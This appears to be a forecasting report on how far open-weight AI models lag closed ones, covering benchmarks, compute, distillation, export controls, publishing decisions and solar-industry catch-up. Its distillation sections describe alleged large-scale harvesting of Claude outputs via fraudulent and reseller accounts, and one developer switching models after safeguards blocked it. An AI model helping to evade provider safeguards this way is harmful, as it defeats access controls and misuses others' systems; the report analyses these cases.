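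CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes results on GPQA and FrontierScience, two science tests that mix biology with physics and chemistry. Neither measures the practical laboratory skill that makes biology a safety concern. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. All five models in the table scored between 90% and 96%, so the test no longer separates them. On FrontierScience, a harder set, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the three closed models scored between 79% and 83%, each with a standard error of about three points.

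CAISI ran one test on biology alone, in which GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail. The test scores compliance and detail, "not accuracy", so a model that gave detailed wrong answers would score as well as one that gave equally detailed correct ones. The result therefore reflects the models' safeguards and can't be used to estimate a capability lag.

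Forecasters should not apply the cyber figure to biology. AISI says that its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities, and the two fields differ in ways that could make the lag in biology longer or shorter. A developer can score hacking attempts automatically and train on them at scale, as Z.ai did, but checking a laboratory protocol takes an expert or an experiment, which might slow open-weight developers down. However, much of the biology that AISI tests is knowledge, and open-weight models are already close to the frontier on the knowledge tests above. A forecaster who needs a number for biology now should start from the general lag of four to eight months and widen the range at both ends.

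## How compute, copying and distillation set the size of the gap

Open-weight developers have far less compute than the leading closed developers, but they can copy much of what the leaders do. These two facts largely explain why open models lag by months rather than years. A forecast that extends today's lag into next year assumes that neither the difference in compute nor the ability to copy will change much.

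In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Anson Ho asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by using it more efficiently. The tenfold figure comes from 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Ho considered whether a developer with less compute could catch up by inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' ideas, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. The gap narrows only if followers gain more from a method than leaders do. If everyone adopts a technique that halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer with ten times the compute still has a tenfold advantage.

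### Inventing better methods

Having little compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a simplified procedure for reinforcement learning. A failed idea also wastes less money in a small training run than in a huge one, so followers can take more risks.

Ho nevertheless expects the leaders to invent faster. AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, such as checking that a method still works at a larger scale, and a developer with more compute can test more ideas. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, produced modern language models and reasoning models. Some inventions also save more compute in bigger training runs. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries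 are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs.

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes an advantage that Ho does not discuss, which is that Chinese developers openly build on one another's work, while Silicon Valley researchers swap secrets informally with friends. By July, Lambert was coming round to the view that Chinese developers also get more from each dollar (*Open models recap*). He illustrated this with hypothetical costs for a new generation of models of $10 billion for Anthropic and $4 billion for Moonshot. A Moonshot engineer had told him that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. If that is the main reason, the saving comes from copying and would disappear as Moonshot caught up.

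### Reproducing the leaders' ideas

Ideas leave closed companies through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Competitors also learn from product announcements that an approach works and is worth pursuing. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and that training o1 took ten times as many, though Ho calls the o1 estimate speculative.

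A small academic team did something similar with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Knowing only the outline of its design, the team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months and with perhaps half the compute. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

Even a follower that understood a new idea on the day of its release would need about three months to train a model with it, by Ho's estimate, and the leaders would keep improving during that time. Developers can shorten the delay by improving a model they already have, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

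Leaders copy too. Ho had heard that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, faster than any open-weight developer. Closed developers can also read whatever open-weight developers publish. Followers still have to do their own research, and MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Ho therefore doubts that reproduction offsets much of a tenfold gap. Reasoning models are the main exception, and few other advances have been that large.

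### Distilling the leaders' models

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, calls the model whose outputs are used the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student". In the original method of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible next tokens. Outsiders usually can't see these probabilities for a closed model, so in the current dispute "distillation" means training on the text the teacher writes. The most useful text for training a student is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and closed developers now hide or summarise that reasoning.

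DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. The table gives the number of parameters each model uses per step and its scores on AIME (a mathematics competition for American high-school students), MATH (a set of competition problems) and GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
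| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student stayed within ten points of its teacher on every test. The smallest kept most of the teacher's MATH score but did little better than the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. Ho found that distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less than those with the same MATH score. A forecaster who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation could erase a tenfold compute gap.

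From broader evidence, Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, beat comparable open models on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. Users preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on tests of factual recall.

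Distillation doesn't need much text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to teach models much weaker than R1 to reason more like it. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have drawn 25 times as much from Claude, or 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Lambert thinks that is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. But nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens it takes to improve a model across many kinds of work when it is already close to the frontier.

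### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
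|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |

The later totals are more than ten times the earlier ones, though the periods differ and Anthropic may also have become better at detection. Anthropic alleges that some of the exchanges were customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude, passing off the answers as their own models' work and keeping some for training. If so, a benchmark run through either company's service could partly have measured Claude, which is another reason to prefer tests on the published weights.

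Anthropic bases its February attributions on internet addresses, account data and reports from other companies, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. It also has a stake in the issue because it sells closed models and supports export controls on chips. It argued in February that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. Other accusers have published less evidence. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September it linked people working for Moonshot to a "core cluster" of suspicious accounts, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence. The same month, three US agencies issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies, according to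 eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The companies have said little in public. None of the three accused in February had replied when TechInformed published its account. In June, Chen and Zhang wrote in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment either. But the Chinese government has responded. In July, its Ministry of Commerce said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. In September, the ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

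Analysts have also looked for traces of distillation by comparing the phrases that each model overuses. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from distilling OpenAI's models to distilling Google's Gemini. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this. He has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that evidence was lacking, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. The dates also count against Kratsios's claim, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days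 (three in June and 15 in July) before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot drew mostly on the older Opus models. OpenAI also complained of suspicious accounts, but these grew from 4,000 on 24 and 25 July to 15,000 by 28 July, when Kimi K3 was already on sale. If Anthropic's attributions are right, Kimi K3 probably learned something from Claude, but little of it can have come from Fable 5.

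The totals don't match the quality of the resulting models either. Alibaba drew more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot between May and July, but in July Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand ranked Moonshot and Z.ai ahead of Alibaba among open-weight developers.

Z.ai's case is the best sign that distillation can narrow the gap in a particular skill. According to Anthropic's September report, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers on hacking before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. GLM-5.3 then did much better on hacking tests than GLM-5.2. Z.ai had also trained it in practice environments, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from distillation.

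### How reinforcement learning changes the value of distillation

Developers can use a stronger model's transcripts most directly in supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning instead requires many realistic practice tasks, software to run and grade the model's attempts, and a lot of compute.

Lambert argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning takes up more of post-training. He thinks training on copied transcripts can save developers a few months when a model is starting in a new field, but after that they have to invent hard new tasks themselves. He adds that published research has not found the strongest model to be the best teacher. He also points out that anyone can train on the outputs of Kimi K3 or GLM, and that other developers would have caught up with them by now if distillation were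 enough.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, instead thinks reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a developer can use a stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replies that a big run involves 20 to 40 million attempts, so grading them all with a leading closed model would be slow and "insanely expensive".

By rough arithmetic, the expense seems bearable. If each of 30 million attempts were 50,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 would process 1.5 trillion input tokens, which would cost $7.5 million at its list price of $5 per million. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges in three months suggest that the volume is feasible too. Lambert's point about speed holds up better, since a training run would have to wait for the grader. But Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, Alibaba of using it to help build practice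 environments, and Z.ai of using it to judge outputs and write tasks. Lambert is probably right that imitation alone gets a follower less far than it once did, but the leaders' models can still help provide the graders, tasks and environments that followers need for reinforcement learning.

### Chips and export controls

US export controls limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, where most leading open-weight developers are based. Ho thinks these controls and slow Chinese chip production make it unlikely that the gap will narrow much in the next two to three years, but he is uncertain about what will happen after that.

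Chinese developers can get round the controls by renting chips abroad or buying smuggled ones. Lambert said in July that this had increased "massively" over the previous six to nine months, including chips that Chinese companies use in Malaysia. He thinks developers had much more compute for their latest models than for the generation before. According to The Decoder, Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. There are no public figures on how many restricted chips Chinese developers use, so any estimate of the compute gap could be badly off.

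Chinese chips are also improving. According to Brand, LongCat, the AI team of the Chinese company Meituan, says it trained a recent model entirely on Chinese chips. He expects such chips to be most useful for running models. That also helps with training, because in reinforcement learning a model has to attempt each task before it can learn from it. A developer that moves this work to Chinese chips frees its Nvidia chips for the rest of training.

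Chinese developers also benefit from having fewer users than ChatGPT, which has about a billion, because they can put a larger share of their chips into research. This advantage shrinks as their models attract more users. In July, Lambert and Brand described Moonshot's service as overloaded by demand for Kimi K3.

Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, since a developer needs advanced chips to collect answers and train on them at scale. Training does require those chips, but a developer that gets the same result with a third of the compute needs only a third as many. Export controls therefore slow down a developer that uses distillation but don't stop it.

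### Turning the compute gap into months

A simple calculation shows how large a lag these forces would produce. Let G be the leaders' compute divided by the follower's, and E the follower's efficiency advantage from copying, over and above any savings that the leaders share. The leaders are then ahead by a factor of G / E in effective compute, which means compute adjusted for how well a developer uses it. Suppose that the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. They passed the follower's present level when their own was smaller by G / E, so:

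Lag in months = 12 × ln(G / E) / ln(g)

If the leaders have ten times the follower's compute, and copying makes the follower's compute three times as effective, in line with Ho's "several" times, the remaining gap is 10 / 3, or about 3.3. Ho gives no yearly growth rate, g, so it has to be assumed. If the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year and their methods don't improve, g is 4 and the lag is 12 × ln(3.3) / ln(4), or about 10 months. If their methods also become 2.5 times as efficient each year, g is 10 and the lag is about 6 months.

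| Follower's efficiency advantage (E) | Gap left from tenfold | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no advantage) | 10 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 3.3 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most measured lags fall between four and eight months. With g at 10, a tenfold compute gap produces lags in that range if E is between about 2 and 5, which agrees with Ho's estimate. The agreement is weak support because G and g are both round numbers. G was probably well above ten for a single follower in 2025.

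The formula may also explain why open-weight models have stayed closer to the frontier than one would expect from their budgets. The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap G, so doubling G adds only 3.6 months if g is 10, and six months if g is 4. Lambert has guessed at a similar explanation.

The calculation leaves out two delays. A follower that copies a released model needs time to train its own, which lengthens the lag. A closed developer may finish a model months before releasing it, which shortens the lag measured between releases.

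### The case for widening and the case for closing

The gap will widen if G rises or E falls. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips, and Ho expects this to increase the compute gap in the near term. The leaders are also making distillation harder. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use, and Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds. With g at 10, the lag would grow from about six months to twelve if G doubled to 20 and E fell from 3 to 2. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

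AI could also speed up the leaders' research more than anyone else's, since they can use their best models before release. In April, Ho thought this effect was noticeable at most, but expected it to become important within a few years. Followers would get some of the same help from the models the leaders release. According to Anthropic, Alibaba and Z.ai already use Claude in their research. The effect on the lag in months is unclear. Faster progress shortens the lag for any given gap in effective compute. With the gap at 3.3, raising g from 10 to 30 cuts the lag from about six months to four. But if only the leaders speed up, the gap grows, and the lag could stay the same while the difference in capability increases.

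The gap will narrow if followers get more chips or copy better. If G fell to 5 while E stayed at 3 and g was 10, the lag would be under three months. Rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips all lower G. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) expects copying to continue. Copying is hard to police because resellers spread the traffic over thousands of accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Brand also reports that Chinese developers have begun buying training data and practice tasks from outside suppliers. They may pay less than the leaders did because they are buying later.

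Recent evidence supports doubts that the gap will widen much. Lambert had expected the rising cost of training to pull closed models further ahead, but in July he said the opposite seemed to be happening. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since arrived only 64 days behind on Raschka's measure, though lags are longer on private tests and in hacking, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Better data on compute would help settle the question. In April, Ho's best guess was that the overall compute gap had changed little over time, but he had too few figures for companies' total compute budgets to be sure. The gap in compute used for training runs, which is better documented, had grown somewhat.

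## Why developers publish weights, and what could make them stop

Compute and copying largely determine who can build a model near the frontier, but the gap also depends on whether those developers publish their weights. In October 2026, Meta released two strong models a few days apart, the closed Muse Wonder and the open-weight Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) placed Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with GPT-6 Astra. Muse Spark Open was behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which Chinese developers had published in the summer. If Meta had published Muse Wonder's weights, the gap on those benchmarks would have almost closed that week. Past scores could not have predicted which model's weights Meta would publish.

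### What developers gain by publishing

A developer that publishes weights gives away something expensive, so it has to benefit in another way. For a challenger, the main benefit is users, because people will try a cheap model they can download even if they have never heard of the company. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of traffic through a gateway run by the software company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, describes the release of GLM-5.2 as part of a Chinese effort to win users put off by rising American prices. Zhipu's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium coding plans.

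Low prices also hurt the leaders. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. A company that earns little from frontier models loses much less in a price war.

Other companies publish models to sell what goes with them. Nvidia expects its Nemotron models to increase demand for its chips, and in September 2026 it paid nearly $13 billion for the model library Hugging Face. Amazon sells access to Ergo through its cloud service Bedrock, although anyone else can host the model. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a preview version on Amazon's own chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. Amazon says customers wanted control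 over their AI, and *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) adds that they particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, so an American publisher can gain users without having the best model.

Publishing also helps with recruitment. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work. Publishing also has political support in China, where President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for countries to "encourage open source and openness".

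Some of these motives will probably last longer than others. Nvidia and Amazon benefit from open weights as long as people need chips and hosting. A challenger that publishes to win users has less reason to continue once it has them, because other hosts can then sell its model without paying to train it.

### Companies that changed course

Meta has changed course twice. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that publishing weights cost Meta little because it did not make money by selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and the company kept its next flagship series, Muse Spark, closed.

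Meta began publishing weights again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). When it released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Lambert thinks is the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.

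OpenAI and Baidu moved towards openness after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI published the gpt-oss models that August and released the stronger GPT-5 two days later as a closed model. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models would stay ahead, but in February 2025 the company announced that it would open its Ernie 4.5 models. It published them on 30 June.

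Alibaba has published more models than almost any other developer, but it has kept some of its largest ones closed. It offered Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September only through its own services, while publishing the weights of smaller models. Amazon, by contrast, released its first open-weight model, Ergo.

OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have therefore all published open-weight models weaker than their best. A company with a closed flagship decides partly for business reasons how far its open-weight models lag behind, and it could very quickly shorten that lag or stop publishing weights.

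### How open-weight developers make money

Z.ai has published more about its finances than most open-weight developers because it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' machines, but in the first half of 2026, 86.5% of it came from charging for use of its models on its own service. The table combines figures from Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) and Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running the service.

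| Z.ai, in Chinese yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million | 954 million |
| Research and development | 1.59 billion | 2.13 billion |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion | 2.07 billion |
| Adjusted loss, without share awards and some accounting items | 1.75 billion | 1.96 billion |
| Gross margin on the paid service | −0.4% | 24.6% |

Z.ai's gross profit covered only about 12% of its research spending in the first half of 2026, but its position improved quickly over the summer. Z.ai said its paid service was earning at a rate of $1.6 billion a year in August, or about 900 million yuan that month. At a 24.6% gross margin, gross profit for the month would be about 220 million yuan, or about 60% of average monthly research spending in the first half. This assumes that neither the margin nor the spending changed, and spending will probably rise.

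The company can also raise money from investors. By the end of August its shares had fallen about 60% from their June peak but were still worth over ten times their offering price. The average price of its service more than doubled, so publishing weights has not forced its prices down. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August, which Mozilla records as the first rise in list prices for an open-weight model.

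In mid-2026, Lambert predicted in Interconnects that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising money "as soon as later this year", and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. So far, the strongest developers show little sign of funding trouble. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). On 17 October, Lambert asked why Moonshot and Z.ai had been quiet since the summer, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro six days later. But it is too early to call the prediction wrong, because funding trouble that began in December would affect models released between March and September 2027, and it could hit smaller developers first.

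### Delays, licences and altered models

Z.ai and Moonshot have recently published weights within two weeks of announcing a model. Others took longer. When Lambert wrote in mid-October, Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 and its test scores but had not yet published the weights. By 1 December, Amazon was listing it as an open-weight model. Mozilla's chart of the leading models in September had a separate category for weights that developers had promised but not published. A forecaster who counts such models as open-weight will underestimate the lag.

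Developers may also change a model before publishing it. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Meta says the open version of Muse Spark had extra safety training (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), which Lambert estimates lowered its Intelligence Index score by one point. Changes like these barely affect a general index, but they could widen the gap in hacking or biology.

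Restrictive licences let a developer publish weights and still charge large users. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires products to display "Built with Muse", and companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement. The licence also restricts acceptable uses and applies all these terms to the model's outputs. Lambert says developers use revenue thresholds to get a share of what other hosts earn, and he expects many users to ignore the terms. A forecast about what large companies can afford to use should treat such a model separately from those without these restrictions.

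### Government pressure

The Chinese government has encouraged open-weight releases and considered restricting them, sometimes in the same month. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly out of concern about American models such as Mythos. Nine days later, Xi gave his speech in favour of openness. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that the speech also called for "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance these with openness.

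On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Companies would have to register before exporting these technologies. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could publish models and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models online without restriction, but the rules would cover transferring the technology or running it on foreign servers. The proposal would therefore make it harder to publish a model, but not to build one or sell access to it. It has not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the proposal was still open for comment.

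Mozilla reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026. Lambert thinks a ban could not work, because training a model close to the frontier is cheap enough that another country would do it and publish the result. A ban could still stop American developers such as Meta and Amazon from publishing weights.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. It grades each model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The table is based on ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

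| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a safety margin |

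Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that its own service uses, because people who download the weights will not have those filters. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, so outsiders can't predict which models it will approve.

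The tiers depend on the gap. Any DeepSeek model that sets an open-weight record in hacking will be at least L2, and one that closes the gap in hacking will be L3. The policy therefore makes DeepSeek less likely to publish as the gap narrows. But if another developer publishes a stronger model first, the open-weight record rises, and a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 and become easier to publish.

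### Estimating the two chances separately

A forecast of when open-weight models will match a closed one should estimate, for each developer, the chance b that it will have built a matching model by the target date and the chance p that, if so, it will have published the weights by then. The chance that it will have published a match is b × p. The estimate of b comes from the developer's compute, past scores and any closed models it sells. The estimate of p comes from its past releases, business interests, safety rules and government. In October, b was 1 for Meta at the level of GPT-6 Astra, because Muse Wonder already existed, but p was low.

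With several developers, the chance that at least one will have published a match is:

1 − (1 − b₁p₁)(1 − b₂p₂)(1 − b₃p₃)…

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three Chinese developers each have a 60% chance of building a match and an 80% chance of publishing it. Each has a 48% chance of doing both, so the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. This assumes that the developers decide independently, but a government could stop all three at once. If there is a 20% chance of that, the chance of at least one release falls to 0.8 × 86%, or 69%. A forecaster who instead lowered each developer's chance of publishing to 64% (0.8 × 80%) and still treated the developers as independent would get 77%, which is too high.

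To estimate p, a forecaster has to count the models that developers kept closed as well as those they published. A list of open-weight releases leaves out Muse Wonder and Qwen3-Max, so it would make publishing look certain. Z.ai and Moonshot published all four of their leading models between June and November 2026. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a few cases by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, gives a 5/6, or 83%, chance that the next model will be published. That is a reasonable starting point for a general index, although the four cases come from only two companies and all came before any binding Chinese rule. The estimate should be lower for hacking, given DeepSeek's policy, Moonshot's cuts to its training data and Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3.

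If developers stopped publishing weights, the trend in the backward lag would no longer hold, even if they kept building models at the same speed. If nobody published the weights of a stronger model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag on Raschka's measure would grow from 93 days on 3 December to 273 days, about nine months, by 1 June 2027. A forecast should give the expected lag if publishing continues, the expected lag if it stops, and the chance of each.

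## How followers caught up in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones for only about three years, too short a time to show whether followers usually catch up. Chinese companies started far behind in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, and they now make most of the world's supply of all three. Their histories show how long they took, what helped them, and whether they went on to lead in technology or only in sales. These industries are a biased sample because the followers succeeded in all three, so this section compares them with the chip industry and Western battery makers.

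### Market share and technology

Most research on catching up measures market share. *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) defines catching up as closing the gap in global market share between companies in leading countries and companies in "latecomer" ones. In its standard cycle, a latecomer enters an industry with low costs, gains share as it learns, takes the lead, and eventually loses it to a newer challenger.

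Low wages can explain how followers enter an industry but not how they overtake its leaders. Lee and Malerba argue that overtaking requires a "window of opportunity", opened by a new technology, a change in demand, or a change in government policy. A slump can also open a window, since it bankrupts weak companies and makes entry cheaper for challengers. The old leader often responds slowly because its skills and factories suit the old technology, a problem economists call the incumbent trap.

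A follower can overtake the leader in sales without overtaking it in technology. Samsung passed Toshiba in sales of NAND flash, the memory used in phones and memory cards, but Shin (2015) notes that Toshiba seemed to remain as good at developing it. In AI, market share corresponds to how much people use open-weight models, and technology corresponds to the capability gap.

### Solar panels

China made less than 1% of the world's solar panels when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, according to *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?* (Nahm, 2023). Gallagher (2018) found that within six years it had passed Japan as the largest producer of solar cells, although there was almost no market for them in China.

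Researchers and engineers brought much of the knowledge to China in person. Shi Zhengrong earned his doctorate at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, then helped run research at a solar company the university had spun off. After he returned to China, the governments of Shanghai, Dalian and Hangzhou turned down his plan for a factory. According to pv magazine's *Revisiting the history books*, the city of Wuxi persuaded seven local enterprises to invest $6 million, and Shi contributed $400,000 and his know-how in return for a quarter of the new company, Suntech. His colleague Ted Szpitalak ordered and installed the equipment. According to the Australian solar research programme ACAP (2016), Stuart Wenham, who had set up Australia's first similar production line, visited for a week or two at a time to adjust the process and train engineers.

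Suntech produced its first saleable cells in August 2002. It reported capital spending of $2.5 million for 2002 and 2003, when it installed 25 megawatts of capacity. That is about 10 cents a watt, or 20 cents if it spent that amount each year. The German company SolarWorld opened its first line a week after Suntech and spent €40 million on 30 megawatts, or €1.33 a watt. SolarWorld had bought a turnkey line, a complete set of machines ready to run, while Suntech's team had assembled its line from machines bought separately.

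Other Chinese companies did buy turnkey lines, mostly from Germany, Italy and the United States. The German manufacturer Centrotherm began selling them to China in 2000. Nahm explains that the machines contained much of the critical technology, so the buyers did not have to develop it. Former Suntech staff also helped start three of the other leading cell makers. By 2007, Chinese companies were mass-producing cells at least as efficient as their competitors', although Chinese laboratories still trailed.

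People disagree about how much the state contributed. *China's key role in scaling low-carbon energy technologies* (Helveston and Nahm, 2019) notes that some people attribute China's rise in clean energy to massive subsidies, forced technology transfer and theft of intellectual property. For solar, pv magazine rejects most of that account. It reports that the ten leading Chinese companies raised $7 billion on American stock exchanges between 2005 and 2010, while cell capacity in China grew from under 300 megawatts to over 30 gigawatts. German and Spanish subsidies created much of the demand, and in 2007 China made 1,340 megawatts of panels but installed only 20 megawatts.

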